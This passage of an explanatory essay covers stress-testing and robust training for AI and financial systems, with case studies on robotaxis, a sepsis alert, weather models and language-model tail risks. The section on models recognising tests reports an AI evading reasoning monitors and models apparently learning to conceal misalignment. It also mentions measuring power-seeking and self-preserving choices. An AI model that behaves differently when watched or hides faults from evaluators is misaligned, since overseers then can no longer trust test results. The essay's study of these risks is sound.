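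None of this shows that a learned correlation failed. People at Waymo wrote the rule about asking for confirmation, and the cars handled thousands of dark junctions. A learned model may decide when a car is unsure enough to ask, but there is no evidence that it judged badly. The better-supported explanation is that the support system relied on requests being independent of each other. *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, in Mexico Business News, quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, who called the incident an "operational management failure". An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote operators who deal with each car separately would struggle to clear such a jam.

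Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added. KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

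These changes are aimed mainly at power cuts, but other events can also stop many cars at once. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, and Waymo again paused its service in San Francisco (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Neither event tests whether the fix for power cuts works.

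A single incident can prove that a failure is possible and reveal some of the harm it does, but it isn't enough to estimate how often the failure happens. It also doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. That could be true and still leave out the most serious harm of the blackout, because an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car doesn't count as a crash.

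### A hospital alert in the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals have used, alerts staff when enough of a patient's data suggest sepsis. It relied partly on the link between fever and bacterial infection.

In early 2020, covid brought in many patients with fevers caused by a virus. That April, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model because of false alerts. According to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the clinicians' explanation was that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis.

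Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a fever, 30 of whom have bacterial sepsis. An alert based on fever alone is right 30% of the time. Then 200 feverish COVID patients arrive, 10 of whom also have bacterial sepsis. The alert is now right for 40 patients out of 300, or 13%. It is no worse at catching sepsis, but staff have to check three times as many patients to find a third more cases.

Alerts also rose beyond Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports a significant jump in sepsis alerts across four health systems after the pandemic began, even though cancelled operations had reduced the number of patients. But the study counted all alerts, not just false ones. Even an accurate model might have raised more alerts, because the patients who stayed away were often fairly healthy people awaiting planned surgery, while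 many of those who came in were very ill. The increase is therefore consistent with the clinicians' explanation but doesn't confirm it.

The model also performed badly before the pandemic. When Michigan researchers tested it on almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and often raised false alarms.

Staff noticed the false alerts first because they could see them, and the hospital turned the model off within weeks of the pandemic's arrival. Missed cases produce no alert, so finding them took a study of tens of thousands of records. If the pandemic had caused fewer alerts instead of more, the hospital might have left the model on for much longer.

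This emergency is the more likely of the two to be an example of a learned correlation that failed. In ordinary times fever does indicate bacterial infection, so the correlation was real but held only under certain conditions. However, the evidence that it failed consists mainly of the clinicians' judgement and a count of alerts. Nobody tested the model on similar patients whose fevers had different causes.

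In their supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues advised hospitals to set up a committee with varied expertise and to work with developers to monitor such systems continually. Halamka and Cerrato (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*, cited an investigation by the news site STAT and MIT as a reason for clinicians to work more closely with technical staff. All these findings are at least four years old, though, and they provide little information about the alerts hospitals use now.

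### Storms that a weather model has never seen

Weather forecasting allows a much better test because researchers can choose what a model learns from. Traditional forecasts simulate the atmosphere with the equations of physics. Most AI models instead use decades of past weather data to learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out different parts of it. They tested every version on 20 of the strongest tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023, roughly Category 5. They judged strength by central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms and fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa) in all 20.

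| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with all strong cyclones kept | About as good as with the full data |
| All samples with strong tropical cyclones (also a quarter) | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in one ocean region only | Much better than with none, but usually worse than with the full data |

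The second row shows that the amount of data wasn't the problem. Sun and colleagues also trained five copies of each version from different random starting points, so a single unlucky training run can't explain the result.

The version trained without strong cyclones seemed to pull storms back towards the intensities in its training data. If a forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in that data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it predicted a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the forecast indicated an error.

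This version did about as well as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so its average scores alone would have given no reason to prefer a different version.

The model's training data contained equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help, probably because such storms get their energy differently and have a different relationship between wind and pressure. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The model could apply what it had learned to a new place, as long as it had seen storms that worked in the same way.

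This is the only one of the three cases with a controlled experiment, which showed that the missing storms caused the failure. What the model had learned wrongly is less clear. One possible explanation was that it hadn't learned a basic balance between wind and pressure that real cyclones obey. Its forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre, but the version trained on the full data violated it about as badly, so this can't explain why only one of them failed.

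FourCastNet is also only one model, and an older one. Sun and colleagues expect others to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but testing this would require retraining newer models from scratch, which would be expensive. The training data for models in use includes Category 5 storms, so the experiment is a warning about a future storm far stronger than those.

### Record heat, cold and wind

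Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for real events outside the training data. For 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each place and time separately. They compared three leading AI models with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF.

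Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES over the whole year, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further an event exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute that interpretation in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. The AI models in this comparison each give a single forecast and are trained to minimize average squared error. The forecast that minimizes this error is the average of all the outcomes still possible, which is rarely extreme. HRES simulates one way the weather could develop, so its forecast can be as extreme as real weather.

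A short calculation shows how far this argument goes. Write the temperature as

y = m + e

where m is the best possible average forecast and e is the part that nobody could have predicted. Suppose both are normal, y has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and m accounts for 90% of its variance. On days when the temperature turns out to be y, the forecast averages 0.9y. It is 0.3 too low on a day three standard deviations above average and 0.4 too low at four. It also passes the three-standard-deviation mark about 42% less often than the real temperature does. A perfect forecast of this kind would therefore show the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found.

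A single simulation adds random variation of its own, which gives it about the right number of extremes. But that variation is unrelated to e, so on days when a record is actually broken, the simulation is still too low by the same average amount. The argument can therefore explain why the AI models predicted too few records, but not why HRES made smaller errors on them.

HRES may have had useful information that the AI models lacked, or it may just have overpredicted extremes. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out overprediction by also looking at the events that each model had forecast to be records, and HRES still did better. The disagreement isn't settled, though, because Wessel and colleagues cite work in which single AI forecasts contained more information about extremes than physics-based ones after statistical correction.

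Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the AI models tend to make errors on the same events, since the models' predictions of records were correlated. This is weak evidence, because accurate forecasts would be correlated too.

### Newer models that forecast a range

Many newer AI models produce a set of possible forecasts, called an ensemble, which avoids the problem of comparing an average with a simulation. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. WeatherNext 2 did 24% better and WeatherGen 21% better on a standard score for predicting, three days ahead, whether a record would be broken.

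Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London in July 2022, the temperature exceeded every physics forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI models had given substantial probability to temperatures close to it. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16% of the records, but the AI models still had better overall scores for extremes.

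The result depends partly on which weather data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate, which contained 795,818 heat records for the year. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage and did worse on some scores. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models came out ahead again, but by a smaller margin, and about half of the station records were hotter than any forecast in the AI ensembles.

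The newer models predict a tropical cyclone's path better than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts for 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the path better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms. But its peak winds were too weak, and the physics ensemble's were more accurate.

Chalumeau and colleagues also compared the copulas of wind and pressure in FGN's storms and in the reference data. The rank correlations were −0.83 and −0.88, respectively. The model's storms were too weak, but the relation between wind and pressure was nearly right. Underestimating a storm's strength is a milder fault than getting that relation wrong, and probably easier to correct.

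Good average accuracy in predicting storm paths can also hide rare failures. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, one of the earlier AI models, predicted paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

In a talk in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that summer's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. Anyone who judged AI forecasts by one famous event could therefore reach a favorable or an unfavorable conclusion, depending on the event.

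The favourable results show that AI models can now forecast many record events at least as well as physics-based models. But most records exceed the old ones only slightly, and the 2025 cyclones, though rare, were no stronger than the strongest in the training data. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out poor forecasts of events that exceed the training data by more. Testing this would mean retraining the newer models without the strongest events, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

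## How can tests find the failure before an emergency does?

Waymo and the Michigan hospital discovered weaknesses in their systems during an emergency. Banks and investment funds try to find theirs earlier with stress tests, which estimate what they would lose in rare conditions. The tests have three main designs, each with a counterpart for AI systems.

### Three kinds of stress test

The simplest test replays a past crisis. For example, a fund can apply the price changes of October 1987 to its current holdings and add up the losses. Those changes happened together, so nobody has to guess the correlations. But a replay covers only crises that have already occurred. Replaying the market falls of 2000 to 2019 would have made government bonds look like better protection than they have been since.

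AI developers can test a new model by replaying records of past use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from the company's internal use of its coding agent. But once the new model does something the old one didn't, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. A fund that tests a strategy on past prices has the same problem if its own sales would have changed those prices.

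In an invented scenario, the tester chooses the conditions. A fund manager might calculate how much the fund would lose if shares fell by 30% and bonds by 10%. Moving the coin in CoinRun and icing the maze were invented scenarios for AI, as are paired tests with and without a cue. Invented scenarios can include conditions that have never been recorded, but they cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

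A reverse stress test starts from a ruinous loss and works backwards to the conditions that would cause it. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) looks for the combination of market shocks most consistent with both the loss and the historical relations between markets. *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) defines a stress scenario as the most likely state of the risk factors, given that the loss exceeds a threshold. Developers of an AI system can name a failure, such as a collision, and have a program search for the events most likely to lead to it.

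In a simple case there is a formula. Suppose asset returns are jointly normal with an average of zero and a covariance matrix Σ, and w lists the share of the portfolio in each asset. The likeliest way to lose an amount ℓ is for the assets to fall by

x = ℓ Σw / (wᵀΣw)

Take the 60/40 portfolio of shares and bonds, with yearly standard deviations of 16% for shares and 8% for bonds, and ask how it would lose 20% in a year:

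| Correlation of shares and bonds | Likeliest fall in shares | Likeliest fall in bonds | Chance of losing 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 33% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 10% | 4.2% |

With the old negative correlation, the test identifies a crash in shares alone as the threat. If the correlation is positive, the threat is a smaller fall in shares together with a bad year for bonds, and the loss is almost three times as likely. A reverse test that relies on historical relations can therefore miss a crisis in which those relations change, so testers should repeat it with several sets of correlations.

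Real portfolios and AI systems are usually too complicated for a formula to find the most plausible causes of failure. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes running many simulations instead and searching those that end badly for the most plausible causes. This doesn't work if no simulation ends badly enough. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) proposes making observed cases more extreme while preserving the combinations that drive large losses. This can produce a worse version of a familiar crisis, but probably not one that works in a new way.

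### Correlations that cannot all hold

A tester can't set each correlation independently of the others. Suppose every pair among three assets A, B and C has a correlation of 0.9, and the tester changes the correlation between B and C to −0.9. No three assets can behave this way, because if B and C both nearly always move with A, they can't nearly always move in opposite directions.

To prove it, give each asset a variance of 1, buy B and C, and short A. The variance of the combined position would be

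3 + 2(−0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9) = −2.4

A variance can't be negative, so the correlation matrix is invalid and any risk figure based on it is meaningless. In general, the correlation between B and C must lie in the range

ρ(AB) ρ(AC) ± √((1 − ρ(AB)²)(1 − ρ(AC)²))

If A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C must be between 0.62 and 1. A tester who sets it to −0.9 and keeps 0.9 between A and B has to lower the correlation between A and C from 0.9 to −0.62 or less.

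With dozens of variables, it is hard to see which changes to a correlation matrix keep it valid, but a weighted average of two valid matrices is always valid. A tester can therefore combine 70% of a calm matrix with 30% of a crisis matrix. The variance of any position under the combined matrix is the same weighted average of its variances under the original two, and it cannot be negative because neither of those is.

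The limit applies to errors as well as prices. If one safeguard's errors correlate at 0.9 with the errors of each of two others, the errors of those two must correlate with each other at 0.62 at least, even if nobody has compared them. Designers of driving simulators face a similar constraint. If they vary conditions separately, they may create heavy rain on a dry road, and a failure there reveals little about real driving.

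### Searching a simulator for failures

Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, presents a method for finding the most likely path to a failure in simulation. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the goal as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E

where s is the state of the simulated world at each moment, a is an event that the search program chooses, such as a pedestrian's step or a sensor error, and E is the set of failures.

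*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the procedure. The search program picks an event. The simulator carries it out, lets the system under test respond, and returns the likelihood of the event and whether a failure has occurred. The search program receives a reward based on both, and learns over repeated trials to reach failures by likely routes. It needs no access to the tested system's inner workings.

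Suppose a car crashes if a sensor makes one severe error, which has a probability of one in a million, or three milder errors in a row, each with a probability of one in 50. The sequence of milder errors has a probability of one in 125,000, so it is eight times as likely as the severe error. An engineer who listed dramatic faults by hand might overlook that sequence.

Lee used the method to find near-collisions in a prototype system that helps aircraft avoid each other. A variant searches for situations in which one system fails and another does not, so developers can check whether an update has introduced a new weakness. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than an older search technique and identified likelier failures.

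The search doesn't always find useful failures. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that it tends to find unavoidable accidents and to repeat the same few types. If a pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop, the crash is little evidence of how well the car drives. The researchers found a more varied set of failures by building knowledge of driving into the search. Detailed simulators are also slow. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) saved a lot of time by finding failures in a crude simulator and then adapting them to a detailed one.

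A harder problem is that the search depends on the simulator's probabilities. If the simulator treats the failures of two alarm clocks as independent, it will assign a very low probability to both failing together, and the search will focus on other failures. The simulator also has to include whatever fails. A simulation of a single Waymo car with an operator always free to answer could not have revealed the queue for operators that formed during the power cut.

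A search can prove that a failure is possible, but a search that finds none doesn't show how rare failures are. To estimate their frequency, testers need to count failures in a random sample of cases.

### How many trials are enough?

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs enough failure-free trials that a system with that failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

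n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

All 30,000 trials have to take place under stress. If stress makes up 1% of ordinary cases, a tester who samples ordinary cases needs about 3 million of them to get 30,000 under stress. If the system fails once, the number of stress trials needed rises to about 47,000. A system that passes could still fail up to 100 times in a million decisions under stress.

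The trials also have to be independent, but hard conditions tend to cluster. Suppose a calm trading day has a 1% chance of being followed by a crisis day, and a crisis has a 5% chance of ending each day. Over 2,000 trading days, or about eight years, the market would have around 330 crisis days but only about 17 separate crises.

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, gives a minimum for the number of nearly independent blocks in such data:

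n(eff) ≥ n g / (ln(nC) + 2)

Here g is the sum of the two switching probabilities, and C is 1 divided by the long-run share of the rarer regime. In the example, g is 0.06 and C is 6, so the formula guarantees only about 10 independent blocks from 2,000 days. The actual number may be higher, but the same concern applies to AI tests. If a team writes 100 emergencies and rewords each one 300 times, it has 30,000 test cases but far fewer independent ones.

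### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone asks again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests. They compared each model's single most predictable answer with 10,000 random ones:

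| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes matter at this scale. If the judge misread one harmless answer in 10,000, it would wrongly flag about 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but it may still have flagged some requests by mistake.

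Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, so that harmful answers became more common. They then gave each harmful answer x a weight of

p(x) / q(x)

where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version once in 10. In 500 samples, the unsafe version gives about 50 harmful answers. If each has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the researchers would probably have seen no harmful answers at all.

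The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models that answer without written reasoning. The method can also miss a kind of failure that the unsafe version rarely produces.

For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings that kept the meaning. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to the many wordings that users choose.

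### Forecasting from small samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory to estimate the risk from many more queries than they test. For each query they measure p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

One method takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line forecasts the score of the riskiest query in a much larger set.

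Suppose a team tests 1,000 queries. The tenth riskiest produces the behaviour once in a million times (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from the top hundredth of queries to the top thousandth therefore shrinks the size of the exponent by a third. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase in queries will shrink it by another third. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 470, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. The team would have good reason to worry, even though it might never have seen the behaviour in its tests.

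Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error across these sizes was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

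These results mostly concern the probability of one particular sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. A model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were still accurate, but sampling took much more compute. Importance sampling could reduce the compute needed.

The forecasts also did well when Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving options. But the questions were synthetic and multiple-choice, and a model's answers to them may not match what it does when it can act freely.

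The main assumption is that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and the larger sets in their experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests. Angell and colleagues also made accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but they randomly split a single set of rewordings, so versions of the same request could appear on both sides of the split. The evidence supports using these methods to forecast what happens when a million people use a system instead of a thousand, but it doesn't show that they work when an emergency changes what people ask.

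### Recognising a crisis and predicting one

A tester could deal with a change of regime by measuring a system's failure rate separately in calm conditions and under stress, then combining the two. But this requires knowing how common stress will be. Poudel writes the difference between a model's future error rate and its error rate on the training mixture as

(π(future) − π(training)) × (R₁ − R₀)

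where π is the share of crisis cases, R₁ is the error rate in a crisis and R₀ the error rate in calm conditions. The policy that relied on a cue in the earlier worked example had error rates of 80% under stress and 5% in calm conditions. If stress rose from 1% of cases to 10%, its overall error rate would rise by 0.09 × 0.75, or 6.75 percentage points. The policy that used the sound feature had the same error rate in both regimes, so its overall rate wouldn't change.

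Poudel applied this to ten share indices from 2000 to 2025. Poudel trained five types of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then tested them on the following two years. A classifier could tell crisis days from calm ones with about 96.5% accuracy, giving both kinds of day equal weight. But when Poudel estimated the change in the share of crisis days from the training years alone, the forecast changes in error rates had almost no correlation (0.08) with the actual changes. The correlation was 0.73 when Poudel used the true future share.

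The contrast is less striking than it looks. Poudel labelled the crisis days partly by their recent volatility, which was also one of the classifier's features, so the labelling explains some of the high accuracy. The 0.73 is also partly a product of how it was calculated, because both quantities compared include the change in the share of crisis days.

The failed forecast is more informative, but it tested a weak method. Poudel used the chance that a calm day is followed by a crisis day to estimate the share of crisis days over the next two years. In the example with 2,000 trading days, that chance is 1%, although crises make up a sixth of days in the long run. A better method might forecast somewhat more accurately, so the result doesn't prove that the arrival of crises is unpredictable.

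Testers who can't forecast the future share of stress can still use the formula by trying several values for it, but they need examples of stress to measure R₁. Poudel proves that training only on calm data leaves an unavoidable worst-case error, no matter how much data is used, because two worlds can look identical in calm conditions and differ in a crisis. The same reasoning applies to tests that contain only calm cases.

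### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in tests as it does in use, but this regularity can also fail. Many drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so the speeds it records are a poor guide to how fast people drive elsewhere. Similarly, if a language model can recognise a test, its score may reflect only how it behaves when there are signs that it is being checked.

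Test results lose little value if the model recognises a few of the tests as tests, but the loss grows quickly as it recognises more. Suppose a model passes 30,000 stress tests, but it recognised 90% of them and would have passed those however it behaves in real use. Only the other 3,000 provide evidence about real use, and they can only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If it recognised 99%, the remaining 300 can only show that the rate is below about 1 in 100.

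OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the task "metagaming". Researchers can sometimes find it in the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI warns that it may not stay visible there. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that tests are likely to become more misleading over time, so a new model that only matches its predecessor's alignment scores may be less safe.

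A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. A paired test can check this by giving the model the same task with and without signs that it is a test. This works only if the version without signs seems like ordinary use to the model, which is harder to achieve when the model notices subtle clues. Replaying real traffic may help because the tasks come from actual users.

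Pressure to pass tests can also make scores a worse guide to behaviour, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it stops failing may remove the fault, or may only teach the model to hide it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, wrote in June that a large drop in observed misbehaviour could make it more worried, because "models may have learned to evade detection". METR based this concern partly on incidents in which OpenAI's models had tried to conceal evidence of misalignment.

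A clean result can mean that a model is safe or that the tests no longer work. Six days after publishing its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. METR argues that outside evaluators can't settle the question with ordinary tests before release and need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

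## Which changes to training reduce the dependence, and at what price?

When testing shows that a policy relies on a cue, its developers can retrain it with a different objective or different data. These methods differ in what developers need to know in advance, and most of them make the policy somewhat less accurate under normal conditions.

The simplest method is reweighting, which counts some training cases more than others. In the earlier worked example, training switches from the cue to the sound feature once each stress case counts about seven times as much as a calm one. This lowers calm accuracy from 95% to 90%. Developers also need to know which cases are stress cases and how heavily to weight them.

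### Training for the worst group

Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation) doesn't need weights. It chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over g of E[loss(θ) | group g]

Every training example needs a group label, though the model doesn't need one in use.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this on three tasks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In Waterbirds, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is a misleading cue. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The other tasks were to identify hair colour, with gender as the misleading cue, and to judge how two sentences relate, with words such as "never" as a misleading cue for contradiction.

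At first, group DRO helped somewhat on the birds and hardly at all on the other two tasks. The networks were large enough to get almost every training example right, so no group had much training loss left to reduce. Stopping the training early prevented this and gave much better results:

| Task | Ordinary training: average accuracy | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average accuracy | Group DRO, stopped early: worst group |
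|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentences | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst groups rose by 12 to 47 points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4. Evidently the rare group can be very small, as long as it is labelled. But the network had been pretrained on a large collection of other images, so it didn't have to learn what a waterbird looks like from 56 pictures.

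Group DRO ignores how common or serious each group's errors are. In the worked example, a policy that used the cue in calm conditions and the sound feature under stress would have an error rate of 5% in calm conditions and 10% under stress. A policy that always used the sound feature would have an error rate of 10% in both. The first policy is clearly better, but group DRO does not favor it because both have the same worst-group error.

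Group DRO also offers no guarantee for groups that nobody listed. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that leaving out a group can make group DRO worse for that group than ordinary training, or no better even by its own measure. They don't claim that this happens for every omitted group, and in their experiments incomplete labels still helped. On a set of chest X-rays, group DRO used labels for the patients' race but not their gender. Accuracy for the worst combination of race and gender rose from 41.7% to 69.6%, though average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 80.9%.

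### Training on the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from finance and needs no group labels. It is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, write it as

CVaR(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α }

where L is the loss and t is a threshold. Training adjusts t together with the policy.

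Suppose two policies produce these losses on the same ten days, sorted by size:

A: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 20

B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6

Policy A has the lower average loss, 3 compared with 4, so ordinary training selects it. With α at 20%, only the worst two days count. CVaR is (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5 for A and (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5 for B, so CVaR training selects B. The formula gives the same result for A. With t = 5, only the loss of 20 exceeds the threshold, so the average excess is 15/10 = 1.5, and CVaR is 5 + 1.5/0.2 = 12.5. The formula takes the minimum over t because other values can give a higher result, such as 15 when t = 0.

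The fraction determines how cautious training is. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as the fraction approaches zero it becomes the single worst loss, as *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes. If the fraction isn't a whole number of cases, the last case counts in part, according to a formula in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026). At 25% of ten days, the third-worst day gets half weight:

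| Worst fraction | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 25% | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 20 | 6 |

The price of B's safety is clearest on the other eight days, when it loses an average of 3.6 and A loses only 0.6.

CVaR helps only if the losses reflect how much each error matters. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, CVaR is the error rate divided by α, capped at 1, so the sound feature in the worked example never has a lower CVaR than the more accurate cue. If an error under stress has a loss of 100 and an error in calm conditions has a loss of 1, the CVaR of the worst 1% is 80.2 for the cue and 10.9 for the sound feature.

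The CVaR objective doesn't require group labels, but training without them can greatly reduce accuracy. When Gourabathina and colleagues used CVaR without group labels, it improved worst-group accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on four. On the intensive-care records, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.1% to 38.3%, and average accuracy from 80.0% to 54.8%. When they used group labels to choose the method's settings, worst-group accuracy reached 76.2% with no loss of average accuracy.

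It also needs a lot of data. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR training is at most proportional to

(1/α) × n^(−λ/(1 + λ))

where n is the number of examples and a lower λ allows heavier tails. If the losses have finite variance (λ = 1), going from the worst 10% to the worst 1% takes 100 times as much data for the same guarantee. With λ = 0.5 it takes 1,000 times as much. They also show that when tails are heavy, a single observation can change which model CVaR training selects.

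One way to get more from the data is to estimate the extreme losses from moderately large ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, did this with the threshold method from extreme value theory. Their policy protects a trader who has sold a contract that pays out if a share now priced at 100 is worth more than 140 three months later. Each day the policy decides how many shares to hold. The researchers trained one policy to minimise the CVaR of the worst 0.1% of simulated losses directly, and another to minimise an estimate from a fitted tail. In these results, negative losses are profits:

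| Simulated price paths | Loss with direct CVaR | Loss with fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, average | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary, median | −0.63 | −0.40 |
| Extreme, average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |

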